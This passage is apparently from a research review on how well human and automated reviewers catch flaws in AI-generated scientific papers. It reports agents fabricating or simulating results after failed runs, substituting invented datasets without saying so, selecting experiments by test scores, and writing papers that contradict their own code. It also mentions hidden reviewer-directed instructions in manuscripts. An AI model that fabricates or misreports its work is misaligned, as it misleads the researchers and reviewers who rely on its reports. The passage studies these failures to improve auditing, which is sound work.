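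Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. If half of a system's solutions are already in print, as with those Aletheia worked out itself, and a search finds an existing solution 80 per cent of the time, a solution with no match still has a 17 per cent chance of being in print. If the search succeeds only half the time, the chance is 33 per cent. For this reason Feng and colleagues call their own classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They think it highly plausible that people had already found the remaining solutions but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

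Lists of open problems also need to be checked against the literature. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed one problem on re-review because the answer had already been published. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted mathematics, treats reported solutions to open problems as claims, partly because some may later turn out to overlap with earlier work.

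Literature searches also take time that few people have. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of AI agents a broad scope in several scientific fields and leaving them to work. Within weeks the agents had written notes, proofs and draft papers that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. The researchers have found no major scientific error in what they have checked, but they do not claim that all of the work is new.

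## Paper scores checked against code and replication

A literature search can reveal a borrowed idea, but checking whether a result is correct usually requires reading the code or rerunning the experiment. Jansen and colleagues did both for CodeScientist's discoveries after outside researchers had scored the papers. Their study is small, but it gives a direct estimate of precision.

### Nineteen discoveries, two reviews

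CodeScientist's experiments concern AI agents in virtual environments, many of them text-based games. An expert picked 50 ideas, and the system made five separate attempts to write and run an experiment for each. Only 41 per cent of the 250 runs finished successfully, and most of the others ran out of time or debugging attempts. The average run cost about $4, took a little over two hours and produced some 500 lines of code. A language model then flagged an idea for human inspection if at least one of its five runs had produced an interesting result. This left 19 candidate discoveries.

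Three researchers who had published on such agents rated the 19 papers for soundness and novelty, each on a four-point scale. Jansen and colleagues turned each rating into a pass or a fail. A paper failed on soundness only if the reviewer called it unsound, so "minor concerns" counted as a pass. It failed on novelty only if it repeated existing work exactly. Thirteen papers passed on both counts with at least two of the three reviewers.

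One of the study's authors then read the code and logs and tried to replicate the results with more samples. This internal reviewer could veto a discovery that had passed but could not reinstate one that had failed. The reviewer vetoed seven of the 13, leaving six. The table shows the average share of outside reviewers who passed the papers in each group, calculated from the published scores.

| Outcome | Discoveries | Soundness | Novelty |
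|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both reviews | 6 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Passed the outside review, then vetoed | 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Failed the outside review | 6 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

### What the scores were worth

Six of the 13 accepted papers survived the code and replication checks, so the outside review had a precision of 46 per cent. With so few papers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 23 to 71 per cent. Accepting all 19 papers without outside review would have given a precision of 32 per cent (six of 19), so the scores did help.

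The soundness score excluded six of the 19 papers, but the novelty score excluded none, because at least two reviewers passed each paper on novelty. The internal reviewer also criticized all six excluded papers, so there is no sign that the external reviewers rejected good work. Most of the six had faults visible in the text. Three, for instance, compared a new agent only with one that acts at random, which is too easy to beat.

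Among the 13 papers that passed, however, the soundness score barely distinguished survivors from vetoed papers. Given a random pair of one survivor and one vetoed paper, someone who chose the paper with the higher soundness score, tossing a coin for ties, would pick the survivor 56 per cent of the time. Using novelty scores, they would pick it 48 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold would not have helped much either. Four of the eight papers with perfect scores on both scales survived, compared with two of the other five.

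The outside reviewers were careful, and they agreed unusually well on soundness. Krippendorff's alpha for their pass-or-fail votes was 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for ratings at the big machine-learning conferences, though the comparison is loose because those ratings use finer scales. All three passed the same ten papers as sound, but the internal reviewer vetoed five of them. This would be expected if the three outside reviewers read the same manuscript and none could see the defect.

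The same calculation for novelty gives −0.14, slightly less agreement than expected by chance. The reviewers cast eight "not novel" votes, each on a different paper, so no two reviewers agreed that a paper's result already existed.

The kind of claim a paper made predicted whether it survived better than its scores did. Four of the 13 papers reported how well a language model performs some task, such as predicting whether an action in a game will succeed, and all four survived. Six claimed that a new agent beats a simpler one, and only one of those survived. Such patterns are easy to find after the fact in 13 papers, so this one needs testing on new papers. It is plausible, though, because a comparison can go wrong in more ways. Either agent may not work as described, and a lucky run for one of them looks like an improvement.

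### What the internal reviewer found

Discovery 12 is the clearest case of a hidden defect. According to the paper, an agent that builds a graph of its surroundings and checks it before using it does better than one that skips the check. All three outside reviewers passed the paper on novelty, and two passed it on soundness. But in the code, neither agent used its graph. Both picked actions at random, so checking the graph could not have caused the difference.

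One of the paper's side results did hold up. When the language model re-examined the facts it had extracted for the graph, it confirmed only about 80 per cent of them. A single soundness score cannot show that a paper's main claim is false but a minor one is true.

Three other discoveries did not replicate. All three described changes to ReAct, a standard design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting. One added a planner, one a map of connected locations, and one a record of recent actions and whether they had raised the score. Each appeared to beat an agent without the addition, but the effect disappeared when the internal reviewer ran more samples. All three papers had perfect scores for soundness and novelty. Before the runs, the expert who commented on the ideas had also written of the map that "you'd expect this to work".

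CodeScientist's way of selecting results makes such false alarms likely. About 100 of the 250 runs finished. If none of the ideas had any effect and each finished run had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show one by luck, about five runs would still look like discoveries. The real chance is unknown because the flagging did not rely on a fixed statistical test, but the system searched many small experiments for interesting results and wrote a separate report on each experiment. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that their cheap experiments produce false positives and miss all but the largest effects.

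The remaining three vetoes were for different reasons. One paper's agent was partly hard-coded and partly a reinvention of a Markov model, a long-established statistical method. A paper on managing social relationships used a benchmark that the system had made itself. The benchmark was too simple, had few samples and relied on an unvalidated language model as judge. The last paper compared an agent with random play, a weakness for which the outsiders had failed other papers.

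A careful reader could probably have spotted the random baseline and some of the benchmark's faults without opening the code. The number of accepted papers with hidden defects falls from seven to about five of 13 if we count only the cases where the reviewer needed the code or a rerun. A reader who paid attention to sample sizes might also have been more suspicious of some of those five.

The review form used by Jansen and colleagues defined "likely sound" to mean that the method appears sound "assuming faithful execution". A reviewer who chose that rating for discovery 12 made no mistake under this definition, but the resulting score is not evidence that the program did what the paper describes.

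### How far to trust the veto

All of these figures assume that the internal reviewer was right. That reviewer was one person, a co-author of the CodeScientist study who knew that the system had produced the papers. An author has some reason to want discoveries to survive, which makes the seven vetoes more credible and the six approvals less so. Jansen and colleagues call the six "candidate discoveries" and say they may have missed other mechanisms that the papers describe inaccurately. They also accepted some irregularities that were unlikely to change a result, such as testing on the training set when the method had learned nothing from it.

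Several of the surviving results have caveats. A language model helped label the correct answers for the result on predicting whether actions succeed, and some labels were wrong. The graphs in the one surviving agent comparison were simpler than the name suggests. The outside reviewers judged none of the six to be more than incrementally novel.

A second internal reviewer might have judged some flaws differently, particularly weak baselines, which are a matter of degree. The evidence that an agent ignores its own graph is firmer, because anyone can confirm this by reading the code. Evidence from a failed replication is between these two in strength. More samples make luck a less likely explanation, but a rerun can also miss a real effect.

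The published counts of rejected discoveries differ slightly, with 13 of 19 in the text and 11 in the caption of the results table. The table itself lists 13, which matches the six survivors. The text gives reasons for only 12 rejections: six overly simple baselines or models, three failed replications, two major coding errors and one report with too little detail. The missing one is probably a paper on metaphors in virtual environments, whose motivation and usefulness the internal reviewer found unclear. The calculations above use the table's individual rows, so these discrepancies don't affect them.

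The binary scores count both "clearly sound" and "minor concerns" as a pass, so surviving papers may have had better ratings than vetoed papers without the table showing it. A conference that used the full scale might get more out of it. The study also covers only papers that a language model had already flagged as interesting. Nobody reviewed the results from the other 31 ideas, so the number of good results the flagging missed is unknown.

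CodeScientist used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later models write better code, but they may also write more convincing papers about failed experiments.

### Wrong numbers in The AI Scientist's papers

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested another system, The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo start-up Sakana. Their test had a different design but found faults at a similar rate. They gave the system a small program that recommends films, one dataset of film ratings and the goal of saving energy. They also supplied two ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, added ten.

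Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. The other seven produced manuscripts, and four of those contained incorrect or invented numbers, including wrong settings and performance figures. One paper claimed a more energy-efficient algorithm because training time had dropped from 116 to 115 seconds. It did not discuss whether the one-second difference was meaningful or mention that memory use had increased.

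A manuscript can also be wrong even when its numbers came from the program. One of the supplied ideas was e-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on fewer portions of the data to save computing time. The system meant to try two, three, four and five portions but left the setting at two. It also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison, yet it reported that e-fold performed better. Beel and colleagues point out that the technique can save energy but by design cannot outperform the standard method. A reader who knew the technique well could therefore have become suspicious, but would have needed the code to find out what had gone wrong.

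Comparing a paper's numbers with its logs would therefore catch some of these faults and miss others. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a program that traced every number in a report back to its source flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same error. A language model acting as auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound explanation of the fault in 21 cases.

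Such auditors also raise false alarms. On scientific code, Dong's auditor read each program eight times and flagged 88 per cent of the defective ones, but also 69 per cent of the correct ones. It flagged some programs written for a single step because they did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to cover only that step, the auditor flagged 73 per cent of the defective programs and 36 per cent of the correct ones. Some of the "correct" programs may have had defects that the benchmark's tests were too weak to reveal.

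The AI Scientist's originality check performed as badly as the novelty scores for CodeScientist. It searched Semantic Scholar and labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including a well-known way of training on small batches of data. It also approved e-fold cross-validation, although papers using that exact name were available on Semantic Scholar. In earlier trials it had occasionally rejected an idea, so the label was not automatic.

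The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven of its manuscripts. Its main criticism was the single small dataset, which the experimenters had chosen. It overlooked the missing sections, the flawed results and the other serious problems. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted, it rejected nine and accepted one that the conference had rejected. Because the reviewer rejected nearly every paper it was given, its rejection of the seven manuscripts is weak evidence that it can recognize bad research.

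Beel and colleagues did not collect outside scores, so their study cannot show how many of the seven papers a human panel would have passed. They expected reputable conferences to reject the papers, but thought a student who handed one in for a course might pass if the instructor did not look closely at the code. Their test covered one dataset, one research topic and one template. An undergraduate set it up, and a more experienced user might have had fewer failed runs.

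### Data that nobody mentioned

Researchers can make hidden defects easier to detect by designing a task with a known limit on accuracy. Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle in which a program must work out the rule behind sequences of coloured shapes, so that no system could have seen the answers in training. They flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data. A legitimate method could not score much above 80 or 70 per cent, so a higher score would suggest that something was wrong.

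They ran this test on Agent Laboratory and on The AI Scientist-v2, the successor to the system that Beel and colleagues examined. Neither system improperly used the test data. But one of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored 71 per cent, above the limit of 70, and the code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, the system made up a dataset to speed up training or prototyping, according to the logs. Neither paper mentioned the change.

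The run with the invented data reported an accuracy of 66 per cent, well below the limit, so a reviewer looking for suspiciously good results would have had no reason to question it. The AI Scientist-v2 made similar substitutions in five runs, and it also sometimes failed to mention them in its papers. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a preference for getting good results quickly, and they did not find that either system chose its metrics to deceive.

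### Fabricated results and two kinds of judge

Human reviewers in *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had the code but still relied mostly on the text. The study collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and took ten of them through to a finished paper. Three language models took turns devising the ideas and writing the papers, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments. Two of the three, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged the papers with the code attached, so some of the work they judged was their own. Ten people who had reviewed for major conferences also judged the papers, with two reviewers for each.

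According to the automated judges, the results in eight of the ten tasks were based on synthetic or placeholder data. The execution logs for one paper show that the agent tried to run the experiment, ran into errors, and then generated simulated results instead. Chen and colleagues report that this happened even when they had explicitly told the agent not to fabricate anything.

The human reviewers caught some of the fabrications from the text alone. One noticed that the score reported for random sampling was 0.65, when it should have been close to 0.5. Others objected to unrealistically good results. The automated judges found more cases because they looked at the code and logs, whereas someone reading only the paper has no reason to question a plausible invented number.

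On a ten-point scale, the human reviewers gave the papers an average of 4.42 for soundness and the automated judges gave them 3.73. The automated judges disagreed widely, with Google's model giving the papers about 2.3, below the human average, and Anthropic's giving them about 5.2, above it. Both models had the same code, so access to the code alone does not explain the lower automated average.

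The automated judges also disagreed about which system was better. When Chen and colleagues compared their agent with The AI Scientist-v2, Google's model scored The AI Scientist-v2 higher for soundness (5.0 against 2.0), while Anthropic's model scored it lower (2.4 against 5.6). Access to the code is evidently of limited use if the reviewer does not weigh its contents.

The automated judges rated the same papers at about 6.9 for originality, above the acceptance level of 6. An idea can be new even if nobody has run the experiment, so anyone who selected papers by this score would have accepted fabricated results along with the ideas.

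Chen and colleagues also looked for faked results, methods described but never implemented, false citations and mathematical errors. Language models flagged possible problems, and people then checked the evidence. Faked results and unimplemented methods each appeared in more than half of the ten tasks for both systems, and in almost all papers by The AI Scientist-v2. People checked only what the models had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not find problems the models had missed. Ten tasks, most of them about trustworthy AI, are also too few to give a reliable rate for machine-learning research in general.

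### Audits of newer systems

Newer agents write papers that score better. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers the highest scores, which matched the average for human submissions to ICLR 2025 and beat the scores of papers produced by FARS. Agents that could inspect the files behind each paper also reviewed the work, and people made a final assessment. The study concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

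The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because ICLR rejects more than two-thirds of its submissions, and a paper that matches the average submission would usually be rejected too. But someone who saw only the automated scores could easily conclude that the agents had caught up with human researchers.

Other evidence from 2026 points to the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes MLReplicate, a benchmark that graded 45 manuscripts from six research systems. For ten of those manuscripts, 59 per cent of the reviews noted fabricated or unsupported claims. MLReplicate does not check the experiments behind the papers, so the figure reflects only what reviewers objected to and misses any fabrication they believed. Liu and colleagues, in their study of how authors and reviewers adapt to each other, cite a test that put AI systems in situations where honesty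 conflicted with finishing the job. The systems failed or produced flawed output in 34 per cent of 231 runs. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary research, where such conflicts may be rarer.

Some developers now treat the match between paper and code as a separate thing to measure. *Beyond the Text* (2026) proposes checking each claim twice, by reading the code meant to implement it and by running that code to collect evidence. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count cases of "claim drift", an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments. Drift affected between 3.6 and 16.7 per cent of claims in their system, XCIENTIST, depending on the task and the kind of evidence, and three other systems had higher rates in every comparison.

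Wang and colleagues audited their own system. Their measure counts a claim as drifting if the auditor cannot verify it, even if it is true. Most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from having fewer unverifiable claims. A developer could therefore score better on this measure by keeping better records, without making fewer mistakes in the experiments.

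## Review with the code and logs in hand

A complete record helps only if someone compares the paper with it. In studies so far, most reviewers of AI-written papers had only the manuscript, or had the code but still relied on the text. Tang and colleagues required their FARS reviewers to check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw outputs.

### Fifty-five volunteers and 140 papers

Tang and colleagues advertised for reviewers on social media and received 583 applications. They chose 88 people, mostly PhD students, whose research areas matched the papers' topics. All 88 had reviewed before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. Fifty-five of them wrote the 282 reviews over about three weeks in spring 2026. Reviewers picked their own papers, with at most three reviewers per paper, so 45 papers got one review, 48 got two, 47 got three and 26 got none.

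The panel was not fully independent. Two of the 55 reviewers are authors of the FARS paper and work at Analemma, the company that built the system. The published totals do not separate their reviews from the others.

Under the review standard, short papers lost no marks for their length, and a careful test of a sensible hypothesis counted as a full contribution even if the hypothesis turned out to be false. The scores were still low, with a mean of 3.17 and no rating above 6. The table also shows how many reviewers raised an integrity flag, which was meant for deception or for a contradiction between a paper and its files, not for ordinary weaknesses in method. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

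| Overall rating | Reviews | Share of all reviews | Reviews with an integrity flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 8.2% | 10 (43.5%) |
| 2 | 121 | 42.9% | 27 (22.3%) |
| 4 | 88 | 31.2% | 9 (10.2%) |
| 6 | 50 | 17.7% | 1 (2.0%) |
| 8 or 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

On the four-point scales, presentation averaged 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. Only one of the 282 reviews gave a 4 for soundness, and none gave a 4 for contribution.

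The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that reads only manuscripts, gave 165 of the FARS papers an average rating of 5.00, while human reviewers with the code and logs gave an average of 3.23 per paper. The code and logs may not explain the difference, because people might have been just as strict with the manuscript alone. Despite its higher average, the program rated only 1.8 per cent of papers at 6 or above, while the human average reached 6 for 11.4 per cent.

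The overall rating correlated at 0.74 with contribution, 0.65 with soundness and 0.45 with presentation. Tang and colleagues conclude that the papers' main problem was a lack of meaningful, well-supported contributions rather than polish. But the same reviewer gave all the scores on each form, so a good general impression could have raised them together. The correlations also don't show whether the overall ratings were right. Reviewers were more confident in low ratings than in high ones, with confidence averaging 4.30 out of 5 when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6.

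Reviewers could have made much of their criticism from the manuscript alone. Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the reviewers' comments by subject, and 93 per cent of the reviews criticised the experiments, including every review that gave a score of 6. The most common complaints were that a paper used too few datasets or covered too narrow a domain, and that its findings might not carry over to other settings.

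Reviewers praised the work's novelty in 32 per cent of all reviews and in 54 per cent of those that gave a 6. Only five reviews mentioned spurious novelty. By comparison, Gupta and Pruthi's literature search found confirmed close overlap with earlier work in 24 per cent of AI-written documents, though those documents came from other systems. Giving reviewers the code does little to help them judge whether an idea is new, because a repository contains the project's own history, not other people's papers.

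### Did the same evidence bring reviewers together?

For the 95 papers with at least two reviews, the highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 2.00 points, or one step on the scale. Reviewers agreed exactly on 28 per cent of these papers, and for 4 per cent the ratings ranged from 0 to 6. Tang and colleagues consider this level of disagreement normal by the standards of NeurIPS and ICLR.

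The comparison makes the reviewers' agreement look stronger than it was. Nearly three-quarters of all their ratings were a 2 or a 4, so ratings would often be close by chance. Randomly reassigning the same ratings to the papers would give an average gap of about 2.3 points, only slightly larger than the reviewers' actual gap. Some of the low agreement may reflect a narrow range of quality among the papers.

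A developer would most want to select the highest-rated papers. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one review. Of the 95 papers with more than one review, only two averaged 6, which required a 6 from every reviewer. Those 95 papers received 36 ratings of 6, and shuffling their ratings at random would be expected to leave one or two papers with only 6s. The study therefore offers almost no evidence that reviewers could agree on which FARS papers were good enough.

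Tang and colleagues warn that sparse reviewing inflates the number of papers at the threshold. Of the 45 papers with only one reviewer, 14 (31 per cent) received a 6, while reviewers of the other papers gave a 6 only 15 per cent of the time. Having a single reviewer makes it easier for a paper to average 6, but it doesn't make that reviewer more favourable. People chose which papers to review, so perhaps some picked neglected papers on subjects they liked.

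### Were the grave flaws "reliably caught"?

The share of reviews with an integrity flag fell from 43.5 per cent at a rating of 0 to 2.0 per cent at a rating of 6. Tang and colleagues infer that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. If so, a high rating would be a fairly reliable sign that a paper has no violations.

But the same person gave the rating and raised the flag, and a reviewer who discovers that a system invented its results will naturally mark the paper down. Even if violations were spread evenly over good and bad papers, flags would cluster at the low ratings as long as each reviewer found some violations and lowered the rating for them. The papers rated 6 would then be those whose violations the reviewer had missed. Reviewers who liked a paper may also have searched its files less carefully. A better test would check whether one reviewer's rating predicts another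 reviewer's flag.

FA0064, one of the FARS papers, shows that a paper can be rated well and still raise an integrity concern. It proposes a rule for choosing which layers of a language model should process the whole text while the others process only a sliding window of it. Two reviewers rated it 6 and one rated it 4, and they praised its clear hypothesis and practical rule. One of the three also flagged an integrity concern about the underlying files. The paper's average of 5.33 was the highest possible without three 6s, so anyone selecting by average rating would have kept it.

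Tang and colleagues also posted FA0064 on a public preprint server, along with two other papers that had the same three ratings. Before posting, people checked the facts, the citations and the paper's consistency with its files, but left the experiments and results unchanged. The FARS paper does not explain what the concern was or whether it was justified.

Tang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the most serious failures, those a reviewer can verify in the code, were "reliably caught". Their evidence is a count of how often reviewers who described a problem also raised a flag.

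| Problem described in the review | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or faulty experimental design | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Vague or shallow reasoning and language | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused references | 16 | 13 |
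| Errors in mathematics or logic | 7 | 3 |
| Spurious novelty | 5 | 1 |

Reviewers who noticed unreal methods (20 of 22), fabricated results (16 of 21) or bad references (13 of 16) usually considered the problem serious. The figures don't measure how often reviewers noticed these problems, because a fabricated result that nobody spotted is not in the table. Each flag also applied to a whole review rather than a single problem, so a reviewer who mentioned a suspicious result may have raised the flag because of a fake reference.

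The overlap between reviewers gives some idea of how many problems they missed. Reviewers raised 47 flags on 39 papers, so at most eight papers got more than one flag and at least 31 were flagged by only one reviewer. Some of those 31 had no second reviewer. Even so, if every reviewer of a bad paper had flagged it, the 47 flags would have fallen on about 23 papers. If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the flags would have fallen on about 42, which is much closer to the actual 39.

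If every flag was right and all violations were equally easy to find, an overlap of this size would imply that each reviewer caught about 27 per cent of the violations and that about 60 per cent of the papers contained one. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only eight repeated flags, and it would change if some flags were mistaken. Reviewers may also have noticed the same fault but disagreed about whether it counted as a violation. At least one of the eight problems was described in 124 reviews, but only 47 raised a flag. Even so, none of this supports the word "reliably", and the detection rate is similar to that of the medical referees who found about 30 per cent of planted major errors.

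Tang and colleagues do not report how thoroughly reviewers read the files. Reviewers disclosed using a language model for 210 of the 282 reviews, mostly to polish their language or to summarise, and a summary can omit an important line of code.

### One auditor, with and without the logs

Every reviewer of the FARS papers had the files, so the study cannot show what the files added. The researchers who invented the coloured-shape puzzle tested the effect of such files in 2025, using a language model instead of people as the auditor. They gave it each project twice, first as the paper alone and then as the paper with its logs and code.

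Post-hoc selection bias, one of the four flaws tested, leaves almost no trace in a paper. Suppose a research system tries twenty versions of a method, each with a long-run accuracy of 70 per cent. It scores all twenty on the same 500 test questions and writes up the best. If the versions make unrelated errors, luck alone will put the top score at about 74 per cent, and the paper will report an improvement of four points. The code does what the paper describes, the number matches the results file, and anyone who reruns the winning version on the same questions will get 74 per cent again, though new questions would probably bring the score back to about 70. The other nineteen versions appear only in the logs.

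Machine-learning researchers try to prevent this by dividing their data. They fit a method on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and use the test data once, to measure the final choice. The team checked whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 followed this rule. For each system, they took five experiments from each of 20 projects that ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. They repeated each choice ten times.

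Test scores evidently influenced which experiments both systems kept, since a system that ignored them would have made the same choices before and after the reversal. The AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores 82 per cent of the time before the reversal and 31.5 per cent afterwards. It never picked the one with the worst scores before the reversal, but did so 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory changed less. It picked the best experiment 78.5 per cent of the time before and 43.5 per cent afterwards, and the worst 1 per cent of the time before and 10 per cent afterwards. The experiment did not measure how much this selection inflates the results in the systems' papers.

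For the audit, the team assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In both conditions, it received a description of the task and rules for detecting the flaw.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
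| Choosing easy or unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It flagged 47 per cent of the flawed projects and 44 per cent of the clean ones. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time. It caught 67 per cent of the projects with post-hoc selection, up from 32 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

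The gain in accuracy for leakage and metrics comes partly from the study's design. These flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them by hand. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed unchanged, no reader of the paper alone could have beaten chance. The results for benchmark choice and post-hoc selection are more informative because the systems produced more of these flaws themselves. The gain for those two was about 15 to 17 percentage points.

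The auditor also had an easier job than a reviewer, because it knew which flaw to look for and half of its projects were flawed. If only one project in ten had a given flaw, an auditor with the same overall detection and false-alarm rates would be wrong in more than three-quarters of its warnings. Someone would have to go through the code to find out which warnings were right.

The team recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Their results support this for automated auditors, but it is unknown whether human reviewers would improve as much. A model can read long logs within minutes, while a volunteer with ten papers to review may not open them.

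### Agents that review agents

Zhang and colleagues also had the 117 papers they collected reviewed with and without the files, but by different reviewers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the manuscripts alone, and the three coding agents that had written the papers reviewed them with the files. Each agent reviewed all 117 papers, so in a third of the 351 reviews an agent was reviewing its own paper. For the final assessment, two of the study's authors went through each paper together, along with its files and all the AI reviews.

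The human inspectors judged integrity and left novelty to the AI reviewers. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone can verify integrity by checking the reported numbers against the results file, while novelty is a matter of opinion. The table shows the AI reviewers' scores, on a ten-point scale, alongside the inspectors' findings. The scores the AI reviewers gave when they had the files are calculated from the published drops in score.

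| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

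Reviewers who saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's, but Claude Code's papers contradicted their own files about six times as often. When reviewers also had the files, the lead shrank to less than a tenth of a point. They still gave Claude Code the highest marks for novelty and Codex the highest for reproducibility and integrity. Selecting papers for originality would therefore have favoured the agent that misreported its experiments much more often.

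A paper's topic had a similar effect. Some topics, such as computer vision, needed graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models train, while others needed only ordinary processors. Codex's papers on the graphics-processor topics scored 0.61 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, but 0.03 points lower when the reviewers had the files. Kimi Code's scored 0.20 points higher with the manuscript alone and 0.50 points lower with the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

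Access to the files explains only part of the lower scores, because the manuscript-only reviewer was weak. On 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, it scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while the human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points. The human gap is large partly because the conference based its decisions on those scores. Still, a better manuscript-only reviewer might have scored the AI papers lower without seeing any code. The text alone can show that a paper tests one model on one small dataset, which is the kind of weakness the inspectors found in half of the papers.

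The people who ran the study did the inspections themselves after reading the AI reviews, so their percentages are not an independent check on those reviews. The reference figures are also hard to compare with those for FARS, because Zhang and colleagues counted wrong bibliographic details as fake references, while the FARS standard did not count a wrong author or year if the cited paper existed.

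### Starting from the code

In both studies, reviewers compared a finished manuscript with the files behind it. Chen proposes that a conference instead examine the code before any reviewer reads an account of the work. Authors would submit their code, data, software environment, experiment scripts and baselines, along with a short list of claims. For each claim, they would name the script and measurement that support it.

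A system run by the conference would then rebuild the environment, run the experiments, inspect the code and write a report for the reviewers. The report would link each claim to its evidence and show whether the evidence supports it fully, partly or not at all. Authors could not edit the report, but they could correct their code or their list of claims, which would trigger a new run, or appeal if they thought the system had misread something. People would still judge novelty and importance and make the final decision.

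The invented paper about the game-playing agent is a useful test of this plan. A system that only reran the experiment and compared results with claims would mark the claim as supported. A system would find the unread memory only by tracing how the program uses its data, and the extra moves only by comparing the agent's settings with the baseline's. Chen's protocol includes both kinds of check, but how often they would succeed is unknown.

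Post-hoc selection would be harder to detect. The submission that Chen defines contains the scripts for running the experiments, but not the logs of everything the authors tried earlier. Reruns with new random seeds could expose some lucky results, but they would not reveal the nineteen discarded versions. AI research systems could make this easier to fix because they can record every run automatically, as FARS did. The record would be good evidence only if the system could not control what went into it.

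Reruns would also be expensive. Chen gives no estimate, but even at $100 of computing each, rerunning ICLR's 19,000 submissions would cost $1.9 million, and large experiments cost far more than $100. Chen suggests that conferences run a reduced version of expensive experiments and repeat only a sample in full. For work that depends on special hardware or confidential data, a conference would need restricted access or a third party to do the rerun. Rules designed for programs might also put theoretical and qualitative research at a disadvantage.

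The plan relies on AI agents to do most of the checking. Chen cites two tests of such agents. In one, the best agent scored an average of 21 per cent at replicating machine-learning papers. In the other, the best agent reproduced 21 per cent of results on the hardest tasks. The results date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents would probably do better, but they could still make false accusations, and people would have to hear the appeals.

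Authors might also try to manipulate the checks. Chen mentions a report of 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions meant to make AI reviewers more favourable. Authors could hide similar instructions in code comments, or write a program that behaves differently when it detects that a reviewer is running it. Chen recommends that the system treat all submitted text as untrusted and run the code in isolation, with randomised tests.

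Chen presents this as a proposal and has no results from a working system. The evaluation plan includes planting defects such as leaked data, hand-picked seeds and results typed directly into the code. It also includes a trial in which some reviewers receive ordinary manuscripts and others receive the generated reports. Researchers would compare how long the reviews take and how many unsupported claims each group finds. Chen also lists a comparison with ordinary artifact review, in which reviewers have the manuscript and the files but no AI assistance or generated report. Their results would help show how much of any improvement comes from having the code.

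## AI-written papers before conference referees and specialists

Few outsiders have time to check a paper against its code and logs. Developers who want an independent verdict on an AI research system often send its papers to a conference instead, where the referees don't know which papers were written by AI. A referee usually knows the general field and spends a few hours on the paper. A specialist who has worked on the same question for months can judge it more closely, but is harder to recruit and may already favour a particular answer.

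### Three papers at a workshop

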